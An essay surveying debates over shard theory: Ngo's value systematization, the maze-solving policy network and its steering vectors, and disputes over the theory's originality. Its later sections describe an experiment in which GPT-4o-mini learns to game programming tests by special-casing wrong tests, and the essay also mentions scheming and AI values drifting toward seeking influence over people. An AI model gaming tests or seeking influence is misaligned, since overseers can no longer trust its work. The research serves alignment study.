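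The model's author replied with an example about someone camping in a forest who hears crunching sounds at night and feels alarmed without knowing why. Later the camper works out a rule about such sounds, and then realizes that its purpose is to avoid an ambush. Knowing this, the camper can take precautions that the alarm alone would not have prompted, such as choosing a campsite away from a noisy waterfall or warning a child. The author thought this process would continue, with avoiding ambushes and finding places with plenty of prey becoming special cases of some broader goal, until a single goal covered them all.

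Both proposals cover more of the middle than the September post did, and they lead to different agents. If heuristics share a planner and keep control of it, the agent can become very capable while still having many values. In the forest example, however, becoming capable removes them. Neither participant offered an experiment to decide between the two proposals. The commenter who appears to be Turner complained several times that he couldn't tell what the model's more abstract steps would look like in a real network.

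### Ngo's own answer

*Value systematization* presents Ngo's own proposal for how values become coherent. In the process he describes, an agent learns to represent its earlier values as examples or special cases of simpler and broader ones. Simplicity pushes the agent towards a few broad values, while conservatism pushes it to keep the ones it already has. Someone who cares far more about simplicity than conservatism may become a utilitarian, while someone who balances the two better might merge several worries about pollution and wildlife into a general concern for nature.

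The process can also remove values. Ngo describes a person who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, decides that honesty matters only when it does some good, and starts lying whenever it is useful. He thought an AI that wanted emotional connections with people, or to appear trustworthy, might systematize these wishes into a desire for influence over people. He wrote that, in shard terms, negotiations could produce coalitions that leave some shards with almost no power. He was therefore sceptical of anyone who used shards to argue that the risk from AI is very low, though he thought research on shards was valuable.

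In a values handshake, by contrast, the honesty shard would influence the agreement and bid against any plan to stop being honest. One of Ngo's readers made a similar objection, asking why an agent that values X, Y and Z would rewrite itself to value W instead, merely because W summarises them. The agent could use W as a shortcut and keep checking that the results still served X, Y and Z.

Ngo answered that the old values often don't give definite instructions. Two moral rules can conflict, and an agent with only the rules has no way to decide between them. Finding the broader value gives the agent a way to decide, but it also changes what the agent takes the rules to mean, much as Darwin changed what biologists meant by calling an organism well fitted to its environment. This is a plausible reason for an agent to accept W, but it doesn't show that the agent would let W overrule the original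 values where they were already clear.

Ngo had named simplicity and conservatism as the pressures and suggested that training might create both, for example because each update changes a network only slightly. But he conceded that this account was very speculative, and he had no way to measure either pressure in a network's circuits. His criticism that shard theory leaves out the rise of rational agents is fair, but he couldn't yet trace that rise in a real network either.

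### What Turner meant by heuristics

In his reply to Ngo, Turner said the phrase "assume heuristics" had always suggested to him an "ensemble of shallow statistical functions". He had meant "interchaining and interlocking heuristics from which intelligence is gradually constructed". He saw the shard view as mostly about how smaller shards make up intelligence, including agency, and the order in which they develop.

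The baby's heuristics depend on one another, unlike the functions in a simple ensemble, where each function votes based on the situation and removing one removes only its vote. If she had not already learned to grab, she would have turned, seen the juice and got nothing, so the habit of turning would not have formed.

Calling values "just heuristics" leaves out how later heuristics depend on earlier ones, and with that, path dependence and the growth of planning. A reader of this version would still learn that heuristics activate in particular contexts, but would have no reason to expect claim 5, that shards combine into more coherent agency. Shard theory's original short summary is partly responsible for this reading, because it mentions heuristics but not planning.

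Ngo, however, had already considered the idea of construction and had asked how it happens. Turner's reply mostly restates what he intended, since "gradually constructed" only names the process Ngo wanted him to explain. The September post does describe a mechanism, but it explains the baby's development only up to her first crude plans.

Turner denied that he had been ignoring the question. He said he had written about it once in some detail, and he mentioned his diamond story and his exchange with Wei Dai as discussions of how an agent's values might settle into one utility function. He could have written more, but he "got stuck and burned out" before getting past introductory material. He felt he was failing to convey many of his intuitions, and he resented being told that everyone already knew the theory. He added in a footnote that LessWrong's review had since shown him that more people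 appreciated the posts than he had realised. Another participant offered to interview him and try writing the introductory material.

This account explains why a reader in late 2023 would find the middle of the theory missing. It also makes Ngo's summary harder to call a distortion, because he could only summarise published work. Turner also stopped because theoretical progress had come to seem less important. He hadn't yet confirmed even the basic suspicion that real systems develop several shards that activate in different situations, so he decided to look for evidence instead.

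### A mouse, some cheese and a corner

Turner told Ngo that he had later found this evidence in a network that solves mazes. He supervised the study, which Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) published as *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. The setting resembles the maze with a red exit that Turner described to Jacy Reese Anthis in 2022.

Langosco and colleagues, who also trained the CoinRun agent, had trained the network to control a mouse that earns a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese. In all 100,000 training mazes, the cheese was somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. Mini and colleagues then put the cheese elsewhere. In some mazes the mouse still went to the cheese, in others it went to the top-right corner instead, and sometimes it reached neither.

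To find out whether the choice depended on the situation, they looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the corner separate at some point, which they called the decision square. They tried to predict the mouse's choice from three distances:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner,
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese,
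- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when any of the three distances was larger. Together, the distances predicted its choice correctly in 82.4 percent of mazes. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right in 71.4 percent, so using the distances removed more than a third of the errors.

The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most to accuracy, which fell to 75.9 percent without it. Contextual activation would lead one to expect this, because all the mouse's rewards had come from cheese near that corner. In one maze the mouse went four squares out of its way for cheese on the right, while in another it didn't go even two squares out of its way for cheese near its starting point.

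The riskier prediction was that the straight-line distance to the cheese would affect the mouse's behavior. A mouse that simply wanted cheese as soon as possible would care how many steps away it was, not how far away it was in a straight line through the walls. Turner based the prediction on shard theory and proposed checking for the effect before the project began. That makes it a better test of the theory than his explanation of why people obey a man in a lab coat, where he already knew the result.

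The effect of straight-line distance was small, though, and leaving it out reduced accuracy from 82.4 to 81.7 percent. Mini and colleagues were more cautious about it than about the number of steps. When they analysed 13 networks trained with the cheese in corner regions of different sizes, the effect had the expected direction in nine, was zero in three and was reversed in one. The effects of the other two distances had the expected direction in all 13.

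The network's design could also produce such an effect. Its layers pass information between neighbouring parts of the image, so information about cheese that looks close can reach the mouse's position in fewer layers. If that is the cause, a history of rewards isn't needed to explain the effect. The researchers had also expected the mouse to prefer the cheese when its decision square was close to the top-right region. An earlier analysis that controlled for other distances found the opposite, which they said confused them.

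### Steering the mouse

Mini and colleagues next looked inside the network. About halfway through, it has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers, or 32,768 numbers in total. They found 11 channels by eye whose high values moved with the cheese. In one of these, channel 55, they set a single number to 5.5, about nine times the usual value at the cheese's location. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze corresponding to that number.

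They measured this control by the probability of each step on the direct path to a target. If the path has *t* steps, and the policy gives probability π(aᵢ | sᵢ) to the correct action at step *i*, the score is the geometric mean

P = (π(a₁ | s₁) · π(a₂ | s₂) · … · π(aₜ | sₜ))^(1/t)

On mazes of 13 by 13 squares, changing channel 55 alone gave an average score of 0.647, and changing all 11 channels gave 0.695. These scores are average probabilities per move, not the chances of reaching the target. On a path of ten steps, the mouse would make no wrong moves only about 1.3 percent of the time at the first score and 2.6 percent at the second, although it might still arrive after a detour. It was harder to steer the mouse to targets far from its usual route to the corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than any of these edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

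In another experiment, the researchers tested what the 11 channels carry by replacing their values with values from a different maze. The mouse's most likely move at the decision square changed in 11 percent of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40 percent when it was in a different place. The channels therefore carry mostly, but not only, the cheese's location.

A commenter on LessWrong asked why anyone should call channel 55 part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese, when it might just encode a belief about where the cheese is. Another result from the study supports this objection. The researchers recorded the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese in view. When they subtracted this "cheese vector", the mouse mostly ignored the cheese. They had earlier reported that the median probability of choosing the path to it fell from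 0.81 to 0.03 across 100 mazes. But adding the vector didn't make the mouse seek cheese more, as it should have if the vector measured how much the mouse wanted cheese. The researchers concluded that subtracting it probably hides the cheese from the network.

In shard theory's terms, channel 55 looks more like part of the world model than like a shard. A shard would include the later computations that turn "cheese here" into a push towards the cheese, and Mini and colleagues did not trace those. They also found a separate vector that drew the mouse towards the top-right corner. In some mazes, adding this vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects without interference. This is the best evidence in the study that the network has at least two influences that researchers can change separately.

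The study counts against the idea that the network learned one wrong goal, such as always going to the top-right corner. It is much less useful against Ngo, because someone who assumed that networks are just sets of heuristics would also expect separate habits of going to nearby cheese and going to that corner. Mini and colleagues suggested that policy networks in general may be well understood as pursuing several context-dependent goals. Even if that is right, it doesn't show how such goals become a planner.

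The mouse's network has no memory from one step to the next. It only takes an image of the maze and chooses one of five actions. It can't examine its own values or foresee how training would change them, so it couldn't show anything like a values handshake. The study also describes a network that had already finished training, whereas Turner told Ngo that the order in which shards develop was central to his view. A commenter on Lawrence Chan's summary proposed a CoinRun experiment that would be a better test of that part of his view.

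## The reading that shard theory says nothing new

Turner resented being told that everyone already knew shard theory. A reviewer of the September post on LessWrong made the complaint in more detail, writing that most of the theory's claims were at least roughly true, but that almost none of the true ones were original. Other researchers had already described them, the reviewer said, mainly in work on active inference and predictive processing and in models of the mind as many agents. The reviewer found the newer claims mostly confused, including the argument that human values are inaccessible to the genome and what the reviewer called naive intuitions about reinforcement learning.

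The reviewer also disliked the theory's vocabulary. Words such as "shard" caught on, but they don't match the terms in the existing literature, so alignment researchers have trouble finding that literature and people from other fields have trouble contributing. The reviewer suspected that people on LessWrong get more credit for reinventing an idea under a new name than for pointing to the original work. Even so, the reviewer thought the theory had brought these ideas to alignment researchers' attention and led some people at AI companies to think about the mathematical structure of human values.

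This is a fair objection about scholarship, and it doesn't misstate any of the six claims. But someone who concludes from it that the theory can't be wrong about anything important, or doesn't need testing, is distorting the theory.

### Where the parts came from

Pope and Turner's second assumption, that the brain builds a world model by predicting what it will experience, is taken almost unchanged from predictive processing. They acknowledged the borrowing, and CHAI also mentioned it in its notice.

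Active inference extends the same idea to action. An agent acts to bring about the observations it prefers, and the theory measures a preference by the logarithm of a probability. If an agent's preferences give feeling warm a probability of 0.9 and feeling cold a probability of 0.1, it prefers warmth by log(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2. Every aspect of an outcome has some such probability, so no single outcome is the goal. This is close to Pope and Turner's idea that people have many values and no single overall objective. Active inference fits claim 4 less well, because the preferences in this formulation are about observations, whereas the baby's shard is about juice rather than its taste.

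The older literature also suggests a different answer to the puzzle of how the genome could make people care about concepts they have to learn. One commenter proposed that evolution could keep the circuits that already specified goals in older animals and connect them to the newer world model through a few shared variables, especially signals from inside the body. Evolution would then not have needed to find the learned concepts in the brain. Hunger, for example, would connect an ancient goal to a modern person's concept of a restaurant.

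But active inference is disputed. A participant in another LessWrong discussion asked around and found nothing they considered support for it, though plenty of smart people seemed to suspect it was right. Finding one of shard theory's claims in the active inference literature therefore shows who had the idea first, but not that the idea is correct.

| Earlier work | What it covers | What it leaves out |
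|---|---|---|
| Predictive processing | The world model in claim 4 | Why an agent values some things in the model |
| Active inference | Many preferences without one overall goal, as in claim 2 | How a schedule of rewards produces them |
| Models of the mind as many agents | Claim 2, bidding, and conflict among parts in claim 5 | Which training would instil wanted values |
| Policy-gradient mathematics | The first half of claim 1 and some of claim 3 | Which goals a trained agent ends up with |
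| Research on goal misgeneralization | The second half of claim 1 | How far agents usually depart from reward |

Claim 6 has no clear predecessor in the table. The reviewer could still be right, because the complaint was only that the true claims were old, and nobody yet knows whether claim 6 is true.

The last row leaves out a difference of degree, which Lawrence Chan had pointed out in his nine-thesis summary. He considered it fairly uncontroversial that a trained agent need not pursue its reward function, and cited work on the problem going back to 2019. But he thought shard theory made "a more aggressive claim", that agents will depart from reward so much that it is a mistake to think of them as maximising it. Anyone who says that researchers already knew claim 1 is right about the weaker version, but Chan himself disputed the stronger one, which suggests that it was not common knowledge.

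### Sotala's habitual subagents

Kaj Sotala, who had written a series of LessWrong essays about the mind as a collection of subagents, had the best case for saying that he had proposed shard theory's ideas first. He also corrected Chan's contrast between shards and subagents by pointing out that subagents can lie dormant too.

He also pointed to one of his earlier essays, in which subagents send competing bids to a selection mechanism. The mechanism picks a winner based partly on reinforcement learning and partly on the subagents' past success at prediction. Some subagents pursue goals, while others, which he called habitual, mostly carry out strategies that reward has strengthened.

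A second essay explained how such habits can look like planning. If a person's anger often causes harm, reward may strengthen a mental rule that blocks the anger, perhaps by producing confusion instead. An observer might then think the person has a confused subagent that wants to prevent anger, although the rule involves no planning.

Chan admitted that he had not reviewed this work. He had based his contrast on formal models from AI safety and an essay by John Wentworth. He would have classed Sotala's model as closer to shard theory than to the subagent models he had in mind, but he still found "habitual subagents" an odd phrase because "agent" suggests a goal. Sotala said that he had gradually moved towards "subsystems" and "parts" later in the series for this reason. Turner had also avoided the word "subagents".

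Sotala's model therefore covers contextual activation, bidding and the difference between reflexes and more purposeful parts. It also gives a more definite account of how a bid wins than the September post does. Summaries are wrong to present bidding as Pope and Turner's invention. But Sotala's comparison covers only how a mind works, not how to choose rewards that would give an AI particular values, which is what Pope and Turner wanted the theory for.

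### Right answers, wrong reasons

A new combination of old ideas can still be useful if it leads someone to an experiment others had not thought of. Turner claimed one such success in August 2025. He and Wentworth had argued in 2022 about an AI whose trainers sometimes reward the wrong thing. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, 2025) reports an experiment on whether a language model could learn to cheat even when training strengthened only honest answers. Turner had suggested that it might. Ariana Azarbal ran the experiments and wrote the post.

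They used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, and gave it programming problems that came with tests. One test in each problem was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating that case specially. One problem, for example, asked for the smallest of three numbers, and a test expected the answer 20 for the numbers 10, 20 and 0. The training had three steps:

1. The researchers added an instruction telling the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution, because otherwise it would get no reward. The model cheated in 28 percent of its answers.
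2. They generated ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones with the help of another model, and removed any remaining cheats. Azarbal looked through many of the answers herself and caught two or three cheats that the other model had missed. The final set contained 146 answers.
3. They trained the model on these answers with the instruction removed, so that it learned to give them in response to the problem alone.

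They called this change of prompt re-contextualization. For comparison, they also trained with the instruction left in, and repeated both kinds of training on answers that were all cheats. They then tested the models on new problems of the same kind.

| Answers used in training | Instruction to pass the tests | Cheating afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All honest | Left in | Fell |
| All honest | Removed | Rose well above the untrained model's level |
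| All cheats | Left in | Slightly higher than in the row above |
| All cheats | Removed | Highest |

One reader objected to comparing the second row with the third. A model trained on cheats with the instruction left in may learn to cheat only when told to, so it is a weak example of what training on cheats can do. Comparing the first two rows avoids this problem because the answers are equally honest in both.

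The reasoning behind the honest programs was often less honest than the programs. In the thoughts it wrote before each program, the model mentioned the tests in 50 percent of the training answers, stated an intention to pass them in 32 percent, and identified a test as wrong in 20 percent. In the problem about the smallest number, it considered a workaround for the wrong tests before deciding to implement the correct logic. In another answer, it planned to satisfy a wrong test but then wrote a correct program instead.

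If *x* is the problem, *z* the written reasoning and *a* the program, then

log π(z, a | x) = log π(z | x) + log π(a | x, z)

Training raises the sum, so it can make both the reasoning and the honest program that followed more likely. The first effect can increase cheating while the second reduces it. Suppose a model thinks about the tests in 10 percent of its answers, and cheats in 40 percent of those and 2 percent of the rest. It cheats in about 6 percent of its answers overall. After training, it might think about the tests in half its answers, as in the training data, but cheat in only 25 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest. Its overall rate would then be 13 percent. The model would cheat less often whether or not it thought about the tests, but more often overall because it thought about them in more of its answers.

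The results from other models fit this account. Training on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers with the instruction removed increased cheating in GPT-4o, but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which cheated often to begin with. Every model cheated more after this training than after training with the instruction kept. A model can pick up traits from a closely related model's output even when nothing in that output seems to express them, which researchers call subliminal learning. This can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also appeared in other models, but it may have contributed in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest.

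The experiment did not test training on the programs without the reasoning. Several readers asked for this test, and one guessed that most of the increase would vanish. Azarbal agreed that it would be valuable. Without it, the evidence that the reasoning causes the cheating is good but indirect. The experiment also covers only one kind of programming task and a multiple-choice version of it. Azarbal and colleagues did not think that removing a prompt explains why leading models cheat today. They worried that any training that makes a model think more about cheating might have a similar result, however well its trainers detect cheats.

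### What kind of reinforcement this was

Turner called the result a win for the idea that reward reinforces earlier computations. He wrote that the trainers had reinforced only the choices they wanted, but that the model had often made those choices for the wrong reasons, because it had been considering a special case. If the finding generalises, a trained model's behaviour depends on which intermediate thoughts were rewarded as well as which answers were.

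That fits claim 1, but the model was imitating a filtered set of answers, so this was not ordinary reinforcement learning. The update has the same form as the REINFORCE rule with a reward of 1 for an honest answer and 0 for a cheat, but the model had produced the answers under a different prompt from the one used in training. In ordinary reinforcement learning the two prompts usually match, as they did in the comparison where cheating fell.

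The other reservation came from a reader who thought the experiment tested whether training on a correct answer strengthens the written reasoning that led to it, not whether it strengthens the computation inside the network. Written reasoning is part of the model's output, so training raises its probability directly. Inside the network, training favours the easiest way to produce the same words, which might not be the way the network produced them before. The reader still thought the claim about the internal computation was probably true to a large extent.

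Turner had made nearly the same distinction in his November 2022 correction to "Reward is not the optimization target". But when he summarized his own theory in his 2025 remarks, he quoted the essay's old wording and left out this qualification.

### Who deserves the points

Turner also claimed credit, giving himself and Pope "a bunch of points". He wrote that before his July essay people had mostly thought of reinforcement learning as a sieve, or as a carrot and stick, and that few had suggested that an agent's reasons for acting control how it generalises. He said Steven Byrnes might be an exception. He had not predicted this exact result, he wrote, only that the general approach was promising.

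Oliver Daniels found the claim confusing. He wrote that researchers had widely discussed AIs that do well in training for the wrong reasons before 2022, under names such as goal misgeneralization and scheming. The first version of his comment described these AIs as "maximizing" reward for the wrong reasons. Someone objected that an AI can receive high reward without trying to maximize it, and that separating the two was one of the main purposes of Turner's essay. Daniels agreed and changed his wording to "receiving high reward".

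The correction shows what can be lost when someone summarises the theory as old. Daniels was right that the worry was familiar, but his first statement of it reintroduced the assumption that claim 1 denies.

Another participant said that in the older stories an AI's bad motive helps it earn reward, whereas in this experiment the model learned to think about cheating even though this didn't help it earn reward. Someone replied that stories about deceptive AI usually do involve training that strengthens deceptive thoughts. Both points are fair, since earlier researchers had described training that strengthens thoughts, but in their stories those thoughts helped the AI earn reward.

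The experiment's design had precedents too. One commenter noted that people had already produced bad behaviour from perfect labels before the view of reward as a chisel became popular. The CoinRun agent is an example. Its researchers moved the coin before testing it, though, whereas Azarbal tested her models on the same kind of problem they had trained on. Another reader recognised that removing the prompt was a known technique called prompt self-distillation. Azarbal agreed that she was exploring a version of it that also filtered out the cheats.

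The best defence of Turner's claim came from a commenter who divided prediction into thinking of a hypothesis and judging how likely it is. The commenter thought that many people who read a description of the experiment in advance would have given the right answer a reasonable chance, but that thinking of an experiment that turns out to be interesting is harder and deserves most of the credit. That standard is sensible, and by it the theory contributed something here even if each of its parts was familiar. But a single success, which Turner explained after seeing the result, doesn't show that the theory will keep contributing.

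One participant described Turner's essay as a bundle of ideas that together differ a lot from what most LessWrong readers believed, although each idea differs only a little. That would explain why both sides could feel misunderstood. Critics can find a predecessor for any one claim, while proponents remember that few people held all of them and drew the same conclusions. The claims also depend on one another. It is standard mathematics that training strengthens what led to reward, and common sense that people have conflicting motives. Proponents infer from these that an AI's motives might form in the same way and that trainers could choose them by choosing the rewards. A list of predecessors leaves out that inference, which critics such as Nate Soares thought was the weakest part of the theory.

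### How much does order matter?

Even people who thought the theory was mostly old disagreed about what it had added. One commenter said that its good parts basically explain policy-gradient learning to people in AI safety, but that the proponents deserve credit because those people needed the explanation. Someone replied that people in AI safety hardly needed it, but had neglected the idea that trainers might shape an AI's goals by choosing rewards carefully. The first commenter was crediting claim 1, and the second something closer to claims 3 and 6, which go beyond explaining the algorithm.

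A third comment reduced shard theory to two changes of emphasis, from simplicity bias to path dependence and from agents with cleanly separated goals to messy heuristics. Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to settle on simple solutions regardless of the order of the examples. The commenter valued both changes but was sometimes frustrated by broad claims of novelty, because they hide the more interesting scientific question of how path-dependent reinforcement learning is.

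This summary leaves out claims 4 and 6, but it is sound advice. Claim 3 relies on path dependence, which researchers can't measure by arguing over who proposed it first. A simple test would be to train one copy of a model on task A and then task B, and another copy on B and then A. If the copies still behave differently after enough training on both tasks, the order mattered.

One reader suggested a similar follow-up to the cheating experiment. Researchers would take the model that had learned to cheat despite training on honest answers and give it ordinary reinforcement learning, still removing every cheat. If the cheating persisted, the early training would have had a lasting effect. If reasoning about cheats is more complicated than solving the problem directly, simplicity bias should gradually remove that reasoning. They could also strengthen the pressure towards simplicity, perhaps by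 penalising long reasoning, and see whether the cheating faded faster.

Another reader thought that, even without a change of method, training for much longer on the same honest answers would eventually bring the rate of cheating below where it started, perhaps almost to zero. The results from the four models don't settle this. Cheating rose in the two models that started low and fell in the two that started high. This might mean that a model's history determines what it learns, but it could also mean that all four were converging on the same rate, in which case their histories would soon stop mattering.
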